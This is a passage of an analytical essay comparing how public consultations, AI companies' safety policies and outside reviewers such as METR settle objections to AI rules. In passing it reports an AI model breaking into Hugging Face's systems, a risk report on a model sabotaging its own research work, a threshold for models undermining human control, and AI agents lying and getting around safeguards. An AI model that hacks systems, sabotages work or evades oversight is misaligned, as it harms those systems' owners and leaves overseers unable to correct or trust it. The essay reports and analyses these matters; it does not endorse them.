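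Organisers also have a lot of influence. The median organiser in Gelauff's sample wrote 23 statements before voting began. Organisers later rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, and Polis doesn't tell participants whether organisers accepted theirs. Some rejections removed duplicates or nonsense, but an organiser could also remove an awkward objection this way.

### A public constitution for Claude

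In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic was already training its model, Claude, with a "constitution", a set of written principles that the model used to judge and revise its own answers. Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 US adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and sought a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

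The groups agreed on most things. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the group-aware consensus scores of 275 statements ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements, covering up to 95 different ideas, and trained an experimental model on the resulting constitution. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

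This was a fairly easy test of the method because the participants had little to disagree about. They were members of the public choosing principles for a chatbot, and none of them would have to pay for the result. Small developers and safety campaigners would probably disagree much more over 30 days' access.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. This is only partly fair, because a large group can't easily push a principle up the ranking against the wishes of a smaller one. But a minority gets this protection only if the software identifies it as a group. People who have an unusual objection but otherwise vote like other participants end up spread among the groups and outnumbered in each.

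In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the public constitution, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3. It didn't adopt the public constitution as a whole.

Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a judge from California and a Vatican official, for the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). This was closer to consulting experts than to the 2023 exercise. One reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic had been open that the document was not a constitution in the legal sense, "flowing from the governed".

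### What OpenAI changed and what it refused

OpenAI used a different method to collect public views on its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant read five to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, rather than the Model Spec itself, then ranked four possible answers to each request and explained the ranking.

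OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate support for the Model Spec, because the language model had already learned from data on human preferences and could have picked the answer people liked even where the Model Spec was unclear. The biggest disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

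The researchers looked for changes that would bring the Model Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In one approach, a language model proposed amendments and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed amendments, and a language model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. OpenAI's internal reviewers then accepted, postponed or rejected the proposals.

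OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI accepted. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new rule allows such content for a broad or unspecified audience and makes clear that this applies to any political topic, including a particular politician, party or campaign. OpenAI clarified the rule in response to the public's views but kept the ban on manipulation.

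OpenAI didn't adopt two more controversial proposals:

| What many participants wanted | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

The first reason reflects a real weakness in the survey. Someone who ranks a single tailored message can judge whether it is useful, but can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a different one to each of ten million voters. OpenAI was right not to treat the rankings as an answer to that question. But the participants never had a chance to consider the risk and change their minds, and OpenAI didn't show them the final amendments. The company also made proposals harder to adopt when they affected rules with more authority, so the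 public had the least influence on the firmest rules, which are the ones most relevant to safety.

The survey's follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), focuses more on how strongly people feel. In the original study, participants had also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (the model should definitely avoid this) to 10 (the model should definitely do this), and could write their own. After cleaning the data, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.

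Hitzig and colleagues published the criteria in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. The core version has at most four compatible criteria for each request, chosen mainly for their high average ratings. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to stick to economics, while others wanted it to discuss gender equality. In the core version, the model is supposed to mention gender equality, and anyone who saw only that version wouldn't know that participants had disagreed. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

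They also tested whether the criteria predicted people's choices. When 982 people ranked new answers, they preferred the answer with the higher score slightly more than 60% of the time. Both versions predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. The project is a tool for studying disagreements and checking how models behave, and it has no rule for turning a high rating into an amendment to the Model Spec.

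### The Habermas Machine

Polis finds agreement among statements that people have already written, while the Habermas Machine writes new ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, 2024) describes it as an AI mediator that works with small groups, typically of five people.

Each participant writes their opinion on a political or social question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system uses a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and shows the group the drafts that do best. The participants rank these and criticise the winner in writing. The system then uses their criticisms to write new drafts, and the participants choose between them.

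More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views also tended to move closer together during the process. That didn't happen when people only read each other's opinions, so the drafting and criticism seem to have caused the shift. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

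The machine's revised statements also gave dissenting views a noticeable place instead of simply siding with the majority. This would help the two people who fear model theft, but only in the groups they joined. If the 100 people who sent submissions on the invented clause met in 20 groups of five, at least 18 groups would have nobody to raise the problem. Someone would have to pass the warning on to those groups.

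A more basic limitation is that the researchers trained the machine to write statements people would approve of, not to check facts. If a group wrongly believes that evaluators never receive a model's weights, the machine can write a clear and popular statement based on that mistake. Convergence within a group isn't evidence of accuracy either. The two groups of malware experts each became more united while moving further apart, so they couldn't both have been converging on the right answer.

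Critics have also asked what people lose when a machine does the negotiating. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a discussion. These relationships are useful in a standards committee because members who spend months arguing over a clause learn why their opponents want it, and they will need that knowledge when they revise the standard. A participant who only approves a machine's wording may not know which objection a phrase was meant to answer.

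The experiments covered general political questions, and the participants weren't bound by the statements they approved. A delegate whose employer must comply with a text has much more reason to withhold agreement, or to misstate an opinion to influence the draft. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* also notes that researchers have done relatively little to measure how well language models perform such tasks, despite a lot of speculation.

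### Do people agree only on generalities?

The main objection to all these methods is that they favour statements too general for anyone to oppose. Nearly everyone can support "AI should be safe", but a drafter still has to decide how many days of testing to require and who pays for it.

Taiwan's debate about Uber is evidence that a bridging method can find agreement on more than platitudes. Both groups wanted fair regulation and considered safety a priority, but they disagreed about whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated and whether its drivers were safer. They also agreed that drivers should have liability insurance, which is specific enough to write into a rule.

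The invented clause shows what such a result might look like. Suppose that the 60 people who complained about delay form one group and the other 40 form another, and that everyone votes on these statements:

| Statement | Agree among the 60 | Agree among the 40 | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Outsiders should check the most powerful models before release | 50 | 36 | 0.72 |
| Small developers may give ten days' access instead of 30 | 45 | 28 | 0.51 |
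| Every developer shall give 30 days' access | 5 | 30 | 0.07 |

The vaguest statement ranks first, as the objection predicts. But the votes also show a specific compromise that most people in both groups would accept. Drafters who look only at the top of the list will miss it, and Polis can't find it unless somebody proposes it. An organiser who notices the split could add the ten-day option while voting is still open. Organisers added statements during 61% of the conversations Gelauff studied.

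The drafters also need to avoid using the popularity of a general statement to justify a specific clause. To check for this, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* gives each clause a justification score. The score multiplies the level of agreement with a public statement, in the group that agrees least, by how strongly that statement implies the clause. In the paper's example, agreement of 0.6 and an implication score of 0.8 give 0.48.

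In the table above, the lowest group's agreement that outsiders should check models is 0.83. But agreeing to a check implies little about how long it should last, so a drafter might give "30 days" an implication score of only 0.2. The clause would then have a justification score of 0.17. The general statement supports having some kind of check, but the drafters must find other support for making it last 30 days.

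Supporters of detailed drafting reply that precision can produce agreement. OpenAI reports in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its staff can often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make a disagreement concrete. This fits the case of the security specialists in the invented Delphi panel, who turned out to be arguing about two different kinds of access. OpenAI's experience is weaker evidence about disputes over values, because people at one company share many of its aims. Precise wording may show small developers and safety campaigners that they disagree even more than they thought.

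Another way to avoid vague results is to have the public choose between finished texts. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions for AI models. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public with at least 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions for the council to consider. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three chosen.

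The council couldn't merely agree that "AI should be safe", because each constitution would already contain detailed rules. But its members would have to accept the rules they disliked along with the rest, much as countries do in a Formal Vote. Later councils could amend the chosen texts, though members who objected to a single clause might have to wait two years for a change.

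## How AI companies decide on their own safety policies

Frazier's council would choose texts that AI companies would have to follow. At present, the companies write their own safety policies and judge the objections to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a policy on the most severe risks from their models, such as help with making biological weapons. A company can change the text of its policy, for example by raising the capability level at which extra safeguards are required. It can also decide, without changing the text, whether a particular model has reached that level. Each company has one set of rules for changing the text and another for judging a model, so an objector needs to know which decision is being made.

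### Who can change the text

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which acts only in an advisory role on these changes. The Trust's trustees have no financial stake in the company and help to choose its directors, but the Trust's other powers may also be limited. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviews the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

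Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to a review at least once a year, after which "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" look at the new version, but it doesn't name those bodies. A staff member of GovAI, a research organisation, complains in frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that readers can't tell who makes which decision, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree.

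| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Whom the company must consult | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group | Nobody named |
| Who decides | Board | Company leadership | Unnamed governance bodies review the text |
| Who can block it | Board | Board | Nobody named |

None of the three companies promises to publish a draft for comment. Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, with a list of the changes. OpenAI and Google also list changes in their policies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to give reasons for any material change. But Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to meet such legal duties, and the duty to give reasons probably applies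 to those documents. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says that some of its internal practices go beyond the law.

Employees have better channels than outsiders, though mainly for reporting that the company has broken its own rules. Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach anonymously and can choose a recipient who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets an update on these reports every quarter. Anthropic also promises to protect people who report, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's employees can raise concerns about violations and about how the company carries out the framework. Neither document sets out a procedure for employees who think a rule itself is bad.

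Suppose Anthropic considered adding the invented clause about 30 days' access to its policy. Nobody would be obliged to read what the 100 people submitted. Most of the sixty who complain about delay would no longer have a reason to, since the clause would bind only Anthropic. If the two who fear theft worked there, they might do better than in any other procedure, because they could ask the colleagues who run the servers what an evaluator could copy. If they worked elsewhere, they could only publish their argument and hope that someone at the company read it.

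### Who decides about a model

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the measures against them. Its experts write a draft and ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report is adequate and what the company will do. They send the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so people above the executives can read a dissenting employee's argument even if the executives rejected it.

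If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. The Trust can therefore veto some uses of the policy, but it cannot veto changes to the policy's wording, including changes to this approval requirement.

At OpenAI, staff test a model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more study. If it has crossed one, the group assesses the proposed safeguards and advises the leadership, which makes the final decision. Under the company's framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's advice.

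The group also depends on the people who do the testing. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Google allows the external release of a model that has reached one of its thresholds only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases (Google, 2026), but the safety framework doesn't mention the forum or explain how a member could object.

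### Anthropic withdraws a promise

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped its best-known commitment, which it had described in 2024 as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The May 2025 version let the company release a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold or if the stronger safeguards were in place.

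The new version of Anthropic's safety policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, or if all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them.

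Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't make the industry safe. If it stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. The company admitted that this situation hadn't arisen yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument therefore depends on a forecast about competitors and on the untested claim that a pause by one leading developer would make the world less safe. An opponent could accept the forecast and still think that a company shouldn't do something dangerous just because a rival will.

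Holden Karnofsky argued for the change inside Anthropic. He thought the specific commitments the company had made before he joined were a mistake, and he preferred ambitious goals. Anthropic's list of changes doesn't record whether any employees objected.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He also thanked the company for admitting the change in advance. In a follow-up post, he pointed out that Anthropic can rewrite the new text whenever it likes, so readers have to trust its intentions. He also shared the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that self-regulation has largely failed if Anthropic doesn't follow its own advice to the industry even while it is ahead.

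Anthropic revised two passages of its policy in April after readers found them unclear, according to its log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). It defined more precisely what it meant by AI doubling the rate of progress, and added that it remained free to pause development even when the policy didn't require it. Anthropic said neither edit significantly changed the substance. Later that month, it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. This strengthened the checks on the company, but Anthropic didn't attribute the change to any objection, and it didn't restore the old commitment.

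### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, covered models that could manipulate people. Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that its highest threshold for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion altogether.

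In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it was focusing more sharply on the risks that matter most. The company now tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that many of the dangers of persuasion needed a response from society as a whole. To address them, the company said it would rely on its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations.

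Mowshowitz replied that the need for a wider response didn't excuse OpenAI from doing its part. He also put OpenAI's argument to o3, one of the company's own models. Its response called the argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended keeping persuasion at least as a subject of research. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer can depend on how someone asks. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put the removal in its headline. A broader review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the clearer structure and the new attention to models that misbehave inside the company, but found the rules on safeguards too vague to be much of a commitment.

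Persuasion stayed out of OpenAI's 2025 policy despite objections. The policy doesn't report any disagreement among staff or explain why large-scale manipulation couldn't cause harm of the required size. Google had similarly thin evidence but included a threshold for harmful manipulation in its framework, labeling it "exploratory" because research on the subject is at an early stage. OpenAI also signed the EU code, which still requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. The objectors therefore got much of what they wanted through a code that OpenAI didn't control.

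### When a company can't rule out a danger

An AI company often has to decide on safeguards before it knows what a model can do. If it waits for proof of danger, missing evidence counts in favour of release. Anthropic reversed the burden of proof in 2024 by requiring its staff to make the case that a model was far enough below a capability threshold.

The company first acted on that rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger "ASL-3" protections. It had clearly ruled out that earlier models could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It could no longer clearly rule this out for Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model could give such help. The protections included tighter security around the model's weights and software that blocks dangerous answers.

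Anthropic revised its ASL-3 security standard eight days before relying on it. The older version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the company could meet the standard without protecting the model's weights against them. Anthropic explained that the danger involved large numbers of users, who were more likely to get round the model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. That may be right, but anyone who had treated the older standard as a promise had almost no time to answer the argument before the company relied on the new one.

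OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra, an unreleased model, in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company also interrupted some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold.

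By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the first to meet the threshold. If the company had waited for that finding, it would have worked on a model with critical hacking ability under weaker security for several more weeks.

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its safety framework before any model reached the critical level. In mid-August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework, partly because another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The September announcement still linked to the 2025 version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

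Google also plans for uncertainty by setting "alert thresholds" in its tests, meant to warn staff before a model reaches a dangerous level. One of its newer thresholds applies when the company can't rule out that a model would seriously undermine human control, but the GovAI critic notes that the framework doesn't specify which tests would show that a model had reached it. Google also concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

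### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the version of the threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling out that level of capability was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

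The revised threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automated research plausibly explains much of the increase. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output might not be enough, because twice as much work doesn't always produce twice as much progress. In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that the threshold doesn't apply if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes.

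In May, METR (2026), a model-testing organisation, found that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The report used a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Risk Report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

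The disagreement continued over Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August. In a November review, METR judged that the report understated the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. That estimate is close to the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but it covers a narrower set of abilities, so it doesn't settle whether the company had crossed its threshold.

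Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His second reason is serious because publishing the evidence might increase the risk it describes. But the same reasoning would justify withholding almost any convincing evidence of acceleration, so outsiders may have to rely on METR's word for as long as that risk remains.

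Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in its 2 November filing it warned investors that it might be approaching the threshold. In the 10 November version, it treated the threshold as already met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Anthropic said it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

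The words "or expect" in the policy made this change possible. Without them, Anthropic could have waited until the acceleration was plain in its own data, when it might have had little chance to prepare. Anthropic made the change five days after METR published its assessment, but it didn't credit METR, and McCandlish had already announced that the company was working on its own analysis. METR's objection may have hastened the decision, but the timing isn't enough to show that the objection caused it.

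Once the threshold is met, the policy also requires at least one outside review of any Risk Report that covers models beyond it and leaves out information readers need to judge the report's conclusions. Before the threshold was met, such reviews were mostly a goal Anthropic was working towards.

### Reviewers inside the companies

A reviewer with access to a company's records can make objections that other outsiders couldn't support. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the company gave it an unredacted copy (METR, 2026). In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access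 and more limited rights to publish.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for providing secure on-site workspace, holding discussions with employees, handling conflicts of interest and resolving disputes. Each group investigates an agreed subject and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

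Neither company appears to have given these reviewers the power to stop a release or change a policy. Bank examiners, by contrast, are backed by a regulator. Anthropic's policy asks formal reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment publicly within 30 days, the same period as in the invented clause, but Anthropic can release a new model without waiting for them. The policy also doesn't require the company to answer their criticisms, whereas a US agency would have to answer a significant comment.

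Publication can still put pressure on a company. Investors, journalists and legislators could read that METR thought Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration. That METR published this is also evidence that access hadn't made it timid. But a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, and METR now works inside two of the leading companies. If it overlooks a problem at both, few other people will be able to notice.

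Anthropic tries to limit this danger by choosing formal reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and don't depend entirely on AI developers for their income and reputation. The Trust must approve the choice. These conditions protect the quality of a review more than its influence, because the executives who receive the criticism still decide how to respond.

### Judging one's own case

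People with a large stake in a dispute don't usually get to settle it, but AI companies decide on their own safety policies. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic describes AI that speeds up its own development as central to its business in its filing, and warns that it will lose to rivals without such AI. Someone who objects that this research is moving too fast is therefore asking the executives to hold back their main commercial plan. Even sincere executives may find that objection less convincing than an outsider would.

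The companies have sometimes decided against their immediate interests. OpenAI interrupted training over a danger it hadn't confirmed, and Anthropic told investors about its threshold shortly before selling them shares. These decisions deserve some weight, but the companies chose to announce them, and outsiders know much less about the objections that executives rejected in private.

AI companies' engineers can answer questions that a standards committee could only guess at, and defenders of the present arrangement argue that only the companies know enough to judge. But METR, an outside reviewer, formed its own view of Anthropic's research after seeing internal data and interviewing staff. Anthropic's advantage came largely from controlling the information, which it could share with an independent judge as well as with a reviewer.

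The argument that companies need to act quickly is stronger. OpenAI made a public announcement within a day of reaching a conclusion about Astra, while the European vote on the draft of EN 18286 took almost three months and ended in rejection. A company that discovers a danger shouldn't have to wait for a committee before it adds a safeguard. It seldom has such an urgent reason to remove one, so speed does little to justify weakening a policy without consulting anyone.

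Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the industry would work best if third parties decided which companies' safety arguments were good enough, but it hasn't given anyone outside the company that power over its own policy. It can publish a new version as late as the day that version takes effect, so people who relied on a promise may not learn that it was dropped until it no longer applies.

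## Whether these procedures work when evidence is scarce

A procedure for settling objections should get the facts right as often as the available evidence allows, treat the people affected fairly, produce a usable text in time, and correct its own mistakes. It can do some of these well and others badly. A company can act within a day and still be wrong, for example. The AI Preferences group, a standards group, listened to publishers at length and missed two deadlines.

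When evidence is scarce, it is especially hard to check whether a procedure reaches correct decisions. If a committee decides that evaluators won't leak a model, and no model leaks for three years, the committee may have been right or just lucky. The ability to correct mistakes also matters more, because there will probably be more of them.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against disasters such as mass casualties. Newsom wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Several of the state's members of Congress had opposed the bill because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause such harm. Casper and colleagues quote both as examples of a wider call for "evidence-based AI policy".

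The same month, seventeen researchers made a similar call in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before committing heavily to dealing with it, because strict rules use up money and attention that might do more good elsewhere. They therefore want research on "marginal risk", the danger AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. If a chatbot tells a would-be poisoner little that a search wouldn't, checking who buys dangerous biological materials may protect people better than restricting the chatbot. To find out, policymakers need ways to decide which studies are credible and to combine studies that conflict. Medicine has GRADE for this, but AI policy has barely begun to develop such methods.

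Some people who worry a lot about AI also defend high standards of evidence. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are true. These standards make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and the IPCC published its first assessment 94 years later. But Cotra thinks that if governments relied less on science, they would be much more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful AI rules.

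Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence isn't a fair sample of the dangers. Researchers study what they can measure, and their tests can measure the wrong thing. One review found that many tests of whether a model is harmless mostly reflected how capable it was. Another examined 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found far more concern with performance than with users' rights or ethics. AI companies also produce or fund much of the research. If every danger has to meet the same high standard of evidence, those that are new, hard to measure or embarrassing to a company will fail most often, however serious they are. For decades, tobacco and oil companies demanded a high standard of evidence in order to delay regulation.

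Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to adopt the labelling requirement, which produces information and costs much less. They list 15 process measures for AI, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks.

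They also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and that the 2024 statement didn't disclose those ties. This is a good reason to read the statement carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 other scholars published a new article in *Science*, this time listing many of their outside interests. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that governments aren't "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". The article recommends outside testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of incidents and legal protection for independent researchers. These measures cover much of Casper and colleagues' list. Casper and colleagues also accept that ignorance can justify delaying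 substantive rules.

They still differ over how to get developers to test their models before release. Bommasani and colleagues would offer incentives, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require it. They may also disagree about what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, counts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with past cases, as well as harm already observed. All three of the report's leaders also signed the *Science* article.

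The invented clause about 30 days' access is a process rule, and outside assessment is on Casper and colleagues' list, but their argument doesn't fully fit the clause. When they defend a duty to register large models, they say the worst outcome of a badly aimed rule is some unnecessary paperwork. A month's wait before every release is a bigger burden than that, and the two people who fear theft think the clause could itself cause a disaster. The argument works better for a version in which evaluators never receive the weights.

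Waiting for better studies is also harder in AI than in most fields. Cotra cites a randomised trial by METR in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down a little. When researchers tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their normal tasks without AI. Cotra is still fairly hopeful because researchers can now study thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards.

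### An experiment with guideline groups

No AI standards body appears to have put the same dispute through two procedures and compared the results. The nearest tests come from medicine. In 2004 Rosalind Raine and colleagues published an experiment on how groups of clinicians in England judge treatments with and without a summary of the research. *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) describes the design.

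The 177 participants, 135 general practitioners (GPs) and 42 mental health professionals, met in 16 groups to consider antidepressants and three kinds of psychological therapy as treatments for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. Half of the groups received a systematic review of the research, half included mental health professionals as well as GPs, and half assumed realistic resources while the rest assumed ideal ones. Each of the eight possible combinations had two groups. Participants first rated 64 statements by post, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). They then saw how their group had answered, discussed the differences at a meeting and rated the statements again in private.

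The groups agreed with the research in only 51% of the 192 scenarios the team compared. Agreement was more likely if a group had received the review, if it consisted only of GPs, or if the research fitted what clinicians already believed. The resources the groups assumed were available made no difference to agreement.

However, *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005) found that none of the three conditions, including the review, significantly changed how much group members disagreed. A chair who looked only at how well a group agreed would therefore have learned little about whether it had followed the research.

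The same programme compared Delphi groups, which worked by post, with groups that met in person. The groups that met reached closer agreement, but the researchers found no clear difference in how often their judgements matched the research. The Delphi groups' results were more reliable, scoring 0.88 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 and 0.65 for the groups that met. This may be partly because Delphi panels can be much larger than groups that have to hold a conversation.

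Participants' ratings depended heavily on their profession. Before the meetings, mental health professionals rated cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue about 1.2 points higher than GPs did. This fits a pattern that *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) found across dozens of studies. Clinicians tend to favour procedures they perform themselves, and people who have to meet performance criteria are more critical of those criteria than others are. By analogy, professional evaluators would probably overrate the clause and developers would underrate it.

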